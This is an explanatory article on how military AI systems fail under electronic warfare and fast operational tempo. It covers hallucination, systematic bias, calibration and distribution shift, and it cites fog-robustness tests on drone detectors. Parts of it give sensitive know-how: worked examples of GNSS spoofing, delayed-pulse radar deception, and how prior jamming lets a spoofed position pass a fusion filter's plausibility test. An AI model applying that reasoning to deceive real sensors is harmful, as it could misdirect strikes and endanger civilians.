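# Hallucination, systematic bias and unpredictable failure of military AI under electronic warfare and high operational tempo

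## The systems, the conditions and the three kinds of failure

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) models for two broad jobs: detecting vehicles, people and radio transmitters in sensor data, and writing the summaries, reports and recommendations that officers read. Both kinds of model make mistakes even under ordinary conditions. In war, an enemy also deliberately corrupts the sensors and radio links that feed them, and the pace of decisions may leave a person only seconds or minutes to check the output. Most of the failures that can result are of three kinds: hallucination (the evidence does not support the output), systematic bias (the errors tend in the same direction) and unpredictable failure (nobody could have foreseen the error from earlier tests).

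"AI" is a loose term. The US Department of Defense applies it to machines that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence, such as recognising patterns or making predictions. This definition appears in *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials told GAO of 378 uses of AI across the department as of February. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists predictive maintenance and matching people's skills to jobs alongside intelligence analysis and planning.

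*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that the term "AI" is so broad that it spoils the debate, because a criticism of one kind of system will not always apply to another. For example, the worry that a chatbot will make up a sentence has no bearing on a drone seeker whose only output is a box around a truck, and the worry that jamming will cut a drone's video has little bearing on a chatbot that a clerk uses at a desk in Virginia. The paper recommends avoiding the term as far as possible and naming the system and its purpose instead. Many real products contain several kinds of model, as the paper acknowledges, so it often helps to ask which component made the error and on what input.

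### From the sensor to the decision

Suppose a small reconnaissance drone circles a road junction at dusk. (The example and its numbers are invented.) A civilian lorry with a long steel pipe on its flatbed is stopped below the drone. The camera records video. A receiver works out the drone's position from satellite-navigation signals, and software combines that position with the camera's angle to place the lorry on a map. A radio link sends the compressed video and the coordinates to a ground station.

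There a recognition model processes each frame. A recognition model assigns a label or location to something in an image, radar return or radio signal. This one draws a box round the vehicle and gives a score to every label on its list: 0.90 for rocket launcher, 0.08 for lorry, 0.02 for everything else. The software keeps the top label. (Some drones carry an edge model, meaning one small enough to run on a drone, vehicle or laptop without a link to a data centre. In that case the labelling happens before the radio link, not after it.)

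Fusion software then combines the label with its other data on that junction: an intercepted radio message from the same valley, a satellite photograph from the morning and a patrol's note about engine noise. The result appears as a symbol on a shared map, with or without the 0.90. A generative model, which produces new text, speech transcripts or images one likely piece at a time, summarises the entries behind the symbol in three sentences for the duty officer. She has two minutes to decide whether to strike the vehicle, send the drone round again or leave the vehicle alone.

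She reads about the lorry without ever looking at it. A model labels a compressed picture of the lorry, a symbol represents that label, and she reads a sentence about the symbol. Each step uses only what the previous step passed on.

A decision support system is software that turns data into assessments or recommendations for a human decision-maker. According to Wood and colleagues, such systems date from the 1970s, and the early ones relied on intricate decision trees; developers have since moved from writing rules by hand towards training on data. Their example of a system that covers most of the path from data to decision is MetaConstellation, made by the US software company Palantir. Palantir says it takes in data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ships' identification signals and social media posts, runs image and text models over them, alerts users when conditions they set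 are met, and answers questions in plain English. Wood and colleagues caution that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without further scrutiny. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, calls the path a "golden thread" that connects sensor data, aggregation, visualisation and decision, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026).

### Recognition models and generative models

The recognition model in the example can answer only from its list, so it cannot answer "lorry with a pipe" if nobody put that label there. In the common design the scores must also add up to one, so some listed label comes out on top however odd the object is. The Ukrainian military analyst Oleksii Hetman describes the drone version in *Without GPS and constant communication*, an article by the Kyiv news agency UNN. The software compares the camera's image with examples that people loaded beforehand,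 then adjusts the engines or control surfaces to fly at the match. It does not "understand" the situation as an operator does.

A generative model uses its input and the text it has already produced to compute how likely each possible next piece of text is, picks one, and repeats. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, ran into this when they asked Microsoft Copilot which military documents would benefit from summarising. When they repeated the conversation on another day, they got extra suggestions for no apparent reason. They consider this inconsistency a major concern for any military use, though they also found that Copilot summarised a handbook and a mission report well. They report conversations rather than a measured error rate, and their Copilot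 ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations old.

Recognition and generative models also make different kinds of errors. A recognition model errs by assigning the wrong label, missing an object or misplacing a bounding box, and testers who have the correct answers can count these errors. A generative model may get one clause wrong in an otherwise correct paragraph.

### What is in use in late 2026

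The Pentagon's Maven Smart System joins most of the steps in the lorry example. The department started Maven in 2017. Its core, as GAO describes it, is software that automatically detects and identifies objects in imagery and video. The platform, which Palantir develops and the government owns, now also takes in intelligence reports and maps, and officials say about 6 million pages of text pass through it a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Marines file their situation reports in it. Stanley says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). A senior official told a conference that it had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

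Maven also appears to contain generative models. Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language model, with OpenAI in the system. It also reports that NATO acquired Maven in March 2025.

GenAI.mil, by contrast, is a portal through which Pentagon staff use commercial chatbots. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the department added versions of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The new models are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, and officials intend ChatGPT for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. About 3 million military and civilian workers have access, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers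 access*. Almost 1.7 million people had used the portal by July, according to Kelley (2026) in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*.

Drone guidance is at the other end of the range, using a recognition model on a cheap onboard computer and no chatbot. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, which dozens of Ukrainian units already fly. A pilot steered the drone towards an old car, selected it and waited for a signal that the software had locked on. He then let go of the stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. The onboard system takes over for the last 500 metres, and its neural network learned to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects from hours of combat footage. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the company that makes it, calls it very different from the AI that runs in data centres.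 *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), an article in a Norwegian engineering magazine, reports that people still fly Ukraine's drones by hand up to that last stretch.

Ukrainian officials and advisers say Russia uses related methods. Murdoch (2026) reports in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that these drones can navigate by stored images of terrain. The jet-powered Geran-4 also carries machine vision that identifies and tracks targets, according to *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone* in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. Adevărul also describes SPECTR, a Ukrainian decision support system that several units are testing. It analyses battlefield data, predicts possible Russian moves and drafts options for commanders.

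### Electronic warfare and operational tempo

Electronic warfare is the use of the electromagnetic spectrum to block, deceive or locate an enemy's sensors and radios, and to protect one's own. Jamming means transmitting interference so that a receiver loses the wanted signal. Jamming over the road junction could cut the drone's video link or its satellite fix. Spoofing means transmitting a false signal that a receiver accepts as real. A spoofed drone may send clear video but place the lorry two kilometres from its true position, with no sign of the error on the officer's screen.

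Jamming is also a main reason why drones carry recognition models. When interference blocks satellite navigation and the control channel, an onboard model can keep guiding the drone towards its target. One of the experts UNN interviewed warns that if a drone flies 200 kilometres on its own and its system makes an error on the way, it could threaten friendly troops or civilians.

The AI has failed when a model turns the input it receives into a wrong output, even if the enemy spoiled that input first. Jamming can also cause failures outside the AI. If the jammer cuts the link and no picture arrives, a radio has failed. If a false position puts a correctly labelled vehicle in the wrong field, the navigation receiver has failed.

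Operational tempo is the rate at which a force makes and carries out decisions. Military writers often describe it with the American colonel John Boyd's loop: observe, orient, decide, act. Decision support systems are meant to shorten the loop by assembling a picture of the situation for the first two steps and ranking the options for the third. Harper reports that Stanley credits Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, which is about 340 a day, or 14 an hour. The total comes from an official's remarks at a conference, and it does not show how many people shared the checking. The rate is a concern because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

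### Three kinds of failure

The officer's summary of the road junction includes the words "the crew has raised the launch tubes", but no entry behind the map symbol mentions tubes or a crew. This is a hallucination, which is fluent or plausible output that the model's input and the facts do not support. NDTV's *How An AI-Generated Intelligence Report Almost Triggered US-China War* (2026) explains that language models generate text from patterns in their training data and can produce a convincing answer without evidence. It discusses a false report about a Chinese ship, which Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

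If the summary reads only "a rocket launcher stands at the junction", it is also false, but the error arose earlier, in the recognition model. The generative model repeated that model's label and invented nothing.

Systematic bias is error that leans the same way across many cases, so averaging or repetition does not remove it. For example, a model trained on footage of hundreds of launchers and hardly any lorries with long loads might label nearly every such lorry a launcher. The officer might reasonably send the drone round twice more to check. If each pass had an independent 10% chance of error, a majority vote over three passes would be wrong only 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028). But when the lorry is carrying a pipe, the model is wrong on almost every pass, so the vote is almost always wrong too, and the three matching labels look like confirmation.

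Unpredictable failure is failure whose time, place or form nobody could have foreseen from earlier tests. Suppose the model labelled lorries carrying pipes correctly in trials. One evening, interference removes strips from the picture, and the model labels one of these lorries a rocket launcher for eleven frames, long enough for the fusion software to post a symbol. The trials included no picture like it, and the model may label the next damaged frame correctly.

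One error can be two of these at once, because the terms describe different things about it. Whether an output is a hallucination depends on the evidence behind it. Bias shows only over many cases, and unpredictability depends on what the testers had tried. If the generative model adds raised tubes every time the word "launcher" appears in its input, the error is both a hallucination and a systematic bias, and it becomes quite predictable once somebody notices the pattern. If the model makes up a regiment's number once, after a garbled radio intercept, the error is a hallucination and an unpredictable failure. A bias can also be unpredictable when it appears only in a kind of terrain where nobody tested the system.

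### Distribution shift and calibration

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Snow, new camouflage or a jammer may change the images. The mix of objects can also change while every image stays sharp, and that alone can greatly degrade the model's performance.

Suppose a model is tested in a trial that matches its training data, with 100 launchers and 100 lorries. It labels 90 of the launchers correctly and mistakes 10 of the lorries for launchers, so 90 of its 100 "launcher" labels are right. The same model, unchanged, is then used above a civilian road where 10 in 1,000 vehicles are launchers and the rest are lorries. It labels 9 of the 10 launchers correctly and mistakes 99 of the 990 lorries for launchers, so only 9 of its 108 "launcher" labels are right, or about 8%.

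A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy, so that 90% of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are right. If only 60 of 100 such answers are right, the model is overconfident by 30 percentage points, and an officer who planned for 10 mistakes has 40. Calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that is right 60 times in 100 and reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its user knows to check its answers. The user cannot tell from a single answer whether a model is calibrated, because a 0.90 looks the same on the screen either way.

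A model that is well calibrated in a trial stays well calibrated only while the data resemble the trial data. If the model had given each of its "launcher" labels a confidence of 0.90, it would have been perfectly calibrated in the trial, but above the road its confidence would have been more than 80 percentage points too high.

A model abstains when it declines to answer, or hands the case to a person, because its evidence is too weak. Abstention often relies on the same confidence score. A rule that sends every answer below 80% confidence to a human would have caught none of those 40 mistakes, because the model reported 90% confidence in each.

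## What jamming and spoofing do to the data a model receives

Interference can leave a model with missing, noisy, false or stale data. Missing data never arrives, as when a jammer cuts a drone's video. Noisy data contains random errors. False data describes an object that does not exist or puts a real one in the wrong place. Stale data was correct when the sensor recorded it but is now out of date.

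A system can detect missing data if it expects a message at a set interval, such as every second. It can usually detect noise too, because a radio receiver can measure the strength of the wanted signal relative to the background. False and stale data are harder to detect because both can look normal. A spoofed position has the same format as a true one, and a video frame from forty seconds ago is as sharp as a live one. Time stamps reveal stale data only if the clocks behind them are right, and many clocks get their time from navigation satellites, whose signals can also be jammed or spoofed.

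Software can also turn one kind of data fault into another before the data reaches the model. If a map receives no new position for a vehicle, it may keep showing the old one, so missing data becomes stale data. A filter that smooths a grainy picture may remove a gun barrel along with the grain. The picture then looks clean, so whoever uses it can no longer see that it was degraded.

### A jammed video link

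The drone over the road junction sends its video by radio, and a formula from information theory sets the most that any such link can carry:

C = B log₂(1 + S/(N + J))

C is the capacity in bits per second, and B is the bandwidth, the width of the spectrum the link uses, in hertz. S, N and J are the powers of the wanted signal, the background noise and the jamming at the receiver, all in the same units. The logarithm to base 2 of a number is the power to which 2 must be raised to give that number, so log₂(8) is 3. The formula treats jamming as random noise. That suits a jammer that transmits noise across the whole band, but one that targets a vulnerable part of the signal may do more damage with less power.

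A link with a bandwidth of 10 MHz has a capacity of 10 million × log₂(101), or about 67 megabits per second (Mbit/s), when the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise and jamming together. The capacity falls to 10 Mbit/s when the signal is only as strong as the noise and jamming, and to 1.4 Mbit/s when it is a tenth as strong. At that point the jammer has removed about 98% of the capacity, but the link still carries data. Real radios carry less than the formula allows.

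In open air, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If a drone is 10 km from its pilot and 1 km from an equally powerful jammer, the jamming reaches the drone 100 times stronger than the pilot's commands. The video travels from the drone to the ground station, so its reception depends on how far the jammer is from the ground station. A jammer close to the target can therefore block the commands while the pilot still has a good picture.

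Suppose the drone's camera needs 8 Mbit/s for a clear picture. If the link carries only 1.4 Mbit/s, the compression software has to discard more than four-fifths of the data. It lowers the resolution, sends fewer frames or drops fine detail, so a steel pipe and a launch tube may both appear as the same grey bar.

If the software does not cut back quickly enough, the link starts to lose packets, the small parcels in which digital data travels. Most video formats send a complete picture only now and then, and otherwise send just the changes since the previous frame. One lost packet can therefore damage every frame up to the next complete picture. The decoder often fills the gap with old pixels or applies new movement to the wrong background, making the lorry smear across the road. If nothing arrives, the last good frame may freeze on the screen. A recognition model that keeps processing the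 frozen frame can return the same label with the same confidence thirty times a second.

### Satellite navigation

*Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) explains that signals from global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS, are weak by the time they reach a receiver because the satellites orbit at around 20,000 km. A jammer that drowns out these signals leaves the receiver without a position, and the vehicle has to switch to another method, such as inertial navigation, which adds up measured movements from the last known position and so becomes less accurate over time. A spoofer can falsify the receiver's position, speed and time.

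Spoofing can therefore give a correct detection the wrong coordinates. If the drone's calculated position is 2 km too far east, the lorry's will be too, but the recognition model's label and confidence stay the same because the picture has not changed.

Field data on such effects are scarce, partly because transmitting interference in the satellite-navigation bands is illegal. *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (2025) reports measurements from Jammertest 2024, an event at Bleik in Norway where such transmissions were legally permitted. Jamming there substantially degraded the accuracy of an affordable commercial receiver.

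Much more is known about ships, which use the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to broadcast the position computed by their GPS receiver. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, analysed these broadcasts from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They predicted each ship's next position from its speed and heading, and flagged reports that were more than 5 km from the prediction, implied a speed above 60 knots or put the ship on land. They found 31 hotspots where the reported positions of many unrelated ships jumped at once, with strong evidence of spoofing in at least 22.

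Jamming leaves gaps in a ship's track, whereas spoofing produces a coherent track in the wrong place. In the Black Sea, ships appeared to sail in near-perfect circles at a steady speed. In the Red Sea, their reported positions jumped onto straight lines tens of kilometres long, as did those of the container ship MSC Antonia before it ran aground in May 2025. Only 3% of the flagged episodes worldwide involved a position on land, so a check for ships on land would have missed nearly all of them.

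The method cannot detect shifts smaller than 5 km, so Raymaker and colleagues treat their count as a lower bound. A tighter limit would have raised false alarms, because reflections and timing errors can shift the position in a genuine report by hundreds of metres. Their check would have missed the lorry's 2 km shift, which is large enough to send a strike to the wrong village.

### Interference in 2025 and 2026

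Interference affected 122,600 flights over northern Europe in the first four months of 2025, according to a count by Sweden, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states reported in *Thousands of flights in Europe affected by Russian GPS jamming* (Volokita, 2025). In April it affected 27.4% of the region's flights, and over 42% in some areas. The Council of ICAO, the UN's civil aviation body, considered a paper from the six states that June. Latvia's Civil Aviation Agency says the International Telecommunication Union used the states' monitoring data to confirm that the source was inside Russia.

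Latvia's air traffic service recorded 1,276 GPS disturbances in 2025, up from 820 in 2024 and 26 in 2022 (Jauns.lv, *GPS traucējumu skaits Latvijas gaisa telpā pērn pieaudzis par 55,6%*). Sweden's Transport Agency received 733 reports between January and August 2025, compared with 55 in all of 2023 (Polskie Radio). A measuring station on the Danish island of Bornholm had logged 30 cases of jamming and spoofing by summer 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025 (Dagens PS, *Rekordmånga GPS-störningar i Östersjön*, 2026).

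The best figures for the 2026 war with Iran come from companies that sell shipping data. Windward counted more than 1,100 ships with disrupted navigation on 28 February, the first day of the war, and Lloyd's List Intelligence logged 1,735 events on 655 vessels by 3 March, each typically lasting three to four hours (Hunt, 2026, *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*). Windward's daily count had passed 1,650 vessels by 7 March (Shukla, 2026, *GPS Jamming Explained*).

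These totals should not be added or compared closely, because one is a count of flights, another of reports and a third of ships. They also describe civilian receivers. Military receivers can use encrypted signals, which are harder to fake, but a strong jammer can still overpower them.

Combat figures for radio links are much weaker evidence. In Mint's *The silent electronic battleground shaping the future of warfare*, an officer in Ukraine's drone forces says jamming suppresses 70% to 95% of the radio-controlled drones his side detects in his sector. This is one officer's estimate, and it concerns radio links, not AI models.

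### Radar and radio-signal sensing

A radar measures the distance to a target by timing a pulse's echo and multiplying half the delay by the speed of light. The pulse spreads out on the way there and the echo spreads out on the way back, so doubling the distance cuts the echo's power to a sixteenth. Noise from a jammer on the target travels only one way, so doubling the distance cuts its power only to a quarter. Noise jamming therefore hides a distant target better than a near one. The radar can usually detect the jamming even when it cannot find the target.

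A more sophisticated jammer records the radar's pulse and replays it late. A delay of 10 microseconds creates a false object 1.5 km behind the jammer, and the false echo can look real because it is a copy of the radar's own pulse. Imaging radar, which combines echoes from many points along an aircraft's or satellite's path into a picture, has the same weakness. Replayed pulses can make false vehicles appear on empty ground, and noise can cover parts of the picture with bright streaks. An error in the radar's record of its own path can also blur or shift the image.

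Other recognition models take radio signals as input. *Compact convolutional neural networks for AI-based drone detection system* (Farkas, Fazekas and colleagues, 2026) describes one built to detect the video transmitters on small attack drones. Software writes the strength of 65,536 successive samples, about 66 milliseconds of signal, row by row into a square greyscale image. Analogue video repeats line after line, so it produces regular stripes that a neural network can learn to find. A second transmitter on the same frequency would add its own pattern over the stripes, and the researchers warn that the result may differ greatly from the training data. Even without a jammer, several networks with near-perfect scores on recorded signals failed on a live receiver.

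*Dim and Small Target Detection for Drone Broadcast Frames* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for the short bursts in which drones transmit their identity and location. Each burst lasts less than 0.7 milliseconds, so it makes a tiny mark on a picture of frequency against time. Noise can hide the mark completely. Strong interference can shift the detector's box from the burst onto the interference, often with a low confidence score. Software can use that low score to flag the box as doubtful. The interference in these recordings was Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and artificial noise, and a military jammer might behave differently.

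### How fusion spreads one false input

On an aircraft, a spoofed position can spread from the GPS receiver to the clocks, the weather radar and the ground-proximity warning, which then sounds a "pull up" alert when no terrain is near (Hunt, 2026, *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*). At sea, a ship's receiver passes the false position to its AIS transponder, which broadcasts it to nearby ships. Redundancy limits the damage. Latvia's aviation agency maintains that the interference does not endanger flights because crews have other navigation systems, Jauns.lv reports.

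Fusion software weights each source by how accurate it is expected to be. A common method sets the weight to one divided by the square of the expected error. Suppose a drone has flown through jamming for long enough that its inertial estimate has an expected error of 1,000 metres. The jamming stops, and the drone receives a spoofed satellite position that is 2,000 metres from the truth but has a reported error of 5 metres. The software gives the spoofed position 40,000 times the weight of the inertial estimate (1,000² ÷ 5²), so the combined estimate is almost exactly at the false position.

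Many systems would first test whether the new position is believable, for example by rejecting any position that differs from the predicted one by more than three times the expected error. Here that limit is 3,000 metres, so the false position passes. It would have failed before the jamming began, when the inertial estimate was still accurate to perhaps 20 metres. The enemy can therefore use jamming to make a later false position more likely to pass the test.

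Agreement between sources can mislead too. Two drones near the same spoofer may both place the lorry 2 km to the east, and software that treats their reports as independent will assign higher confidence to the wrong location. If a patrol then reports the lorry at its true position, the software may put two lorries on the map. A false time causes similar errors, because fusion software matches observations by time. A vehicle at 60 km/h covers 500 metres in 30 seconds, so a 30-second clock error can make one vehicle look like two.

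### Why the gaps are not random

The enemy chooses where and when to jam, so the drone pictures that still arrive are not a fair sample of the area. If a fault instead destroyed one picture in five at random, the remaining four-fifths would still be a fair sample.

Suppose a force uses drones to count rocket launchers in ten villages. Eight villages have one launcher each, and the enemy keeps 16 in each of the other two and jams the drones there. If the force assumes that the two jammed villages resemble the other eight, it will estimate 10 launchers instead of 40. Sending more drones over the eight open villages would make the estimate look more certain without making it more accurate. The jamming is a clue that something in those two villages is worth protecting, but a model that receives only the surviving pictures has no access to that clue.

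Real interference clusters in this way. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025) notes that nearly all the regions with heavy interference to aircraft lie close to conflict zones. A Ukrainian jamming unit described a more local example in The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*. Some Russian drones turn back when they lose their signal and advance again when it returns, so the unit switches its jammer on and off to keep a drone circling until it runs out of fuel. After a while, Russian drones began to avoid the position. If those drones were collecting pictures, their operators would have lost coverage of the area even when the jammer was off.

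### When the link is lost

When the link fails, an edge model still receives clean images, because the camera feeds it through a cable and the radio jamming that ruins the pilot's video doesn't affect them. But the choice of models is narrower, because standard image-recognition networks typically need too much memory and computing power for portable equipment. Farkas and colleagues designed their own tiny networks for this reason. Without a link, an edge model also cannot receive the morning's satellite photograph or a late report that the road is full of refugees.

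Jamming can also prevent the operator from correcting the model. Jamming the video takes away the operator's view, and jamming the control link can make a drone change course, hover, land or fly home, as Geekweek's *NATO buduje strefy ciszy radiowej. Chce kupić zagłuszacze GPS* explains. An operator who loses only the control link may see the drone heading for the wrong vehicle but be unable to stop it.

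Some of Russia's Geran drones already keep flying toward a pilot-selected target after jamming cuts the link, according to The Kyiv Independent. Federico Mantellassi, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, says in RMF24's *„Wojna elektroniczna” coraz większym zagrożeniem. ONZ ostrzega* that forces begin to rely on AI to navigate, choose targets and sometimes attack them when they cannot keep a link to a drone. Losing the link also prevents operators from overruling the AI.

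## How recognition models fail on degraded signals

A drone that has lost its link relies on its own recognition model to interpret images as it flies. Most of these models are neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications and additions with millions of adjustable constants, called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels people have given to example images. One common type of model, the object detector, outputs a box and a label for each object in an image.

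### From pixels to a reported box

A frame reaches the detector as a grid of numbers. A high-definition colour frame has 1920 × 1080 pixels, each with three brightness values. Software usually shrinks the frame, often to 640 pixels on its longer side, to save computing time. A lorry 90 pixels long then becomes 30 pixels long, and a pipe 3 pixels thick becomes 1 pixel thick.

The network's first layers slide small grids of weights, typically 3 × 3, across the picture. At each position they multiply the weights by the pixels underneath and add the results. One grid produces a large sum wherever a bright area meets a dark one, so its output marks edges. Later layers do the same to the sums from earlier layers and respond to combinations of edges, such as a wheel or a long cylinder on a flat surface. Engineers call these responses features.

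At each of thousands of positions, the last layers combine the features into a candidate box and a score for every label on the list. A score can be any number, positive or negative. Many recognition models turn the scores into confidences with the softmax formula:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

Here zᵢ is the score for label i, pᵢ is the confidence in that label, K is the number of labels, and exp(z) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. Suppose the lorry with the pipe gets a score of 5.0 for rocket launcher, 2.58 for lorry and 1.19 for a single label that covers everything else. The exponentials are 148, 13.2 and 3.3, which add up to about 165. Dividing each by the total gives 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the confidences in the road junction example.

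The software then discards every candidate box whose confidence is below a threshold, say 0.5. Where several of the remaining boxes overlap heavily, it keeps only the most confident one, and the operator sees the boxes that are left.

### Misses, false detections and wrong labels

A miss occurs when the correct candidate falls below the threshold. Haze shrinks the brightness difference between an object and its background, which also shrinks the sums that mark the object's edges. Many detectors, including most of the widely used YOLO family, convert each score separately with the formula 1/(1 + exp(−z)) instead of softmax, so every label can have a low confidence at once. A score of 1 gives a confidence of 0.73. If haze lowers the score to −0.5, the confidence falls to 0.38 and the software discards the box, so a vehicle that is in the image doesn't appear on the map.

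Noise can also create false detections, because a detector evaluates so many candidate boxes. YOLOv5, a detector released in 2020, produces 25,200 for each 640 × 640 frame, or 756,000 a second at 30 frames a second. If noise lifted only one candidate in a million above the detection threshold, the operator would see about 45 false boxes a minute.

Blur and compression can change the label instead, because they remove fine detail and leave the outline. Video compression divides a picture into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the weakest fine patterns to zero. At the junction, the long cylinder on a flatbed would survive this and still suggest a launcher, but the straps holding down the pipe, which would have ruled out a launcher, might be lost.

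### Why confidence can stay high on unfamiliar input

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Subtracting 5 from all three scores in the lorry example changes them to 0, −2.42 and −3.81 but leaves the confidences at 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. A confidence of 0.90 can therefore come from strong evidence for a launcher, or from evidence that is weak for everything on the list but least weak for a launcher.

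Unfamiliar input can also increase the differences between scores. If a strange object produces the same features at twice the strength, and the scores double to 10, 5.16 and 2.38, the confidence in "rocket launcher" rises from 0.90 to 0.99. The formula does not lower confidence as a picture becomes less like the training pictures.

Ordinary training does not correct this. It adjusts the network's weights to move its confidence in the right label towards 1, and every training picture has a right label on the list. The network is never trained on objects outside those labels, so its confidence on them is a by-product of weights fitted to other objects.

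In the best-known military example, reported by Defense One in December 2021, the US Air Force trained an experimental targeting program on pictures of a single missile seen at an oblique angle. When it tested the program on pictures of several missiles from almost directly overhead, the program was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence stayed at about 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the experiment, blamed the training data. A new camera angle was enough to cause this overconfidence without any jamming.

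In a comparison Bloomberg published in February 2024, soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, against about 60% for Maven. Maven's figure fell below 30% in snow. Journalists reported both the Air Force and Maven results, and neither comes from a published test that others could repeat. Both results are also old, and the 2026 statements about Maven described earlier do not show whether its accuracy in snow has improved, because they give figures for users, pages of text and targets struck but not for correct detections.

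### A controlled test in fog

Academic tests give more detail, but they cover different models and targets. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) measured how well a YOLOv5 detector finds drones in video filmed from the ground. The study added computer-generated fog at ten densities to 91 clear test videos. Nothing else in the videos changed, so any change in the results came from the fog.

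One version of the detector trained on clear pictures only, and another on an equal mix of clear and foggy pictures. The main measure was mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as a detector finds more of the real objects, raises fewer false alarms and draws tighter boxes. The table gives the average score of three training runs at selected fog densities.

| Fog density setting | Trained on clear pictures | Trained on clear and foggy pictures |
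|---|---|---|
| No fog | 0.567 | 0.515 |
| 0.05 | 0.373 | 0.496 |
| 0.07 | 0.188 | 0.463 |
| 0.10 | 0.066 | 0.365 |
| 0.12 | 0.038 | 0.243 |
| 0.14 | 0.022 | 0.093 |

The detector trained on clear images lost performance in fog mostly by missing drones. Its recall, the share of real drones it found, fell from 92% without fog to 38% at a fog density of 0.07. The boxes it still drew around drones fitted about as well as before. In one example frame, it found the drone at the two lightest fog densities, with falling confidence, and missed it at every higher density, although the drone was still there. The share of reported boxes that were false also rose as the fog thickened.

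Fog-aware training lowered the detector's score in clear weather by about 9%. The detector found 90 of every 100 drones instead of 92, and about 5 of every 100 boxes it reported were false instead of 3. That seems a small loss for a score five times as high at a fog density of 0.10, though someone guarding an airfield where fog is rare might still object to the extra false boxes.

Levy Birkental and colleagues conclude that reliability collapses in light to moderate fog, so a test with only clear and very foggy pictures would miss the range that matters most. The collapse is real, but "light" is relative. Their simulation computes each foggy pixel as

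I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

where J is the clear pixel, A is a fixed grey, β is the density setting and d stands in for distance. The videos contain no distance measurements, so the researchers used a formula that makes d largest at the centre of the picture, which is also where most of the drones are. On a 1920 × 1080 frame, d is about 44 at the centre. The lightest fog therefore leaves only 11% of the original contrast there (t = 0.11), and the thickest leaves 0.2%.

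This also helps explain why training could not prevent the final collapse. A standard picture has 256 brightness levels. In the thickest fog, a black drone would differ from a white sky by about half a level at the centre of the frame. The file cannot store half a level, so that detail is lost and no detector can recover it.

The researchers checked whether the strange geometry caused the result by spreading the fog evenly across the frame. The score was higher at every density than before, but it still fell steeply, from 0.492 in the lightest fog to 0.114 in the thickest. The downward trend therefore looks more trustworthy than the exact scores.

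Upgrading a camera can also make a detector worse until someone retrains it. The researchers gave the detector images 1280 pixels across instead of the 640 it had trained on, expecting that small drones might be easier to find. Recall for small drones fell from 95% to 92% in clear weather, and from 62% to 52% in fog at a density of 0.07. The sharper images contained more detail, but objects appeared at twice the size the detector had learned to recognize.

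### How far fog and synthetic noise can stand in for jamming

Fog is a fair substitute for anything that weakens contrast smoothly across an image, but it does not closely resemble the frozen or smeared frames that a jammed video link produces. A detector on board the drone does not receive those frames.

Detection scores fall differently under other kinds of damage. Levy Birkental and colleagues compare their results with a 2024 study by Munir and colleagues, who tested a YOLOv5 drone detector on images with artificial rain and motion blur. The detector's precision, scored more leniently to accept looser boxes, fell from 95.6 to 47.9 out of 100 in torrential rain and to 21.9 under heavy blur. Motion blur is perhaps closer to battlefield conditions, where a drone shakes and turns sharply to avoid fire. None of these tests included a compressed or interrupted radio link.

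The effect of fog also depends on the type of object. WARLearn, a 2024 method for adapting detectors to bad weather, kept a stable score across the same ten fog densities when its targets were everyday objects in busy scenes. Levy Birkental and colleagues suggest that a small drone against a plain sky has little contrast to lose. A force would have to test its vehicle detector on vehicles to know how well it works in fog.

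Alla, Yahia and Loscri (2025) warn in *TRIDENT* that a model trained on synthetically damaged data can learn the particular character of the artificial noise and then fail on real noise. The same formula produced the fog-aware detector's training fog and test fog, at the same ten densities, so the detector may have benefited from learning the character of the artificial fog, and its results are a best case.

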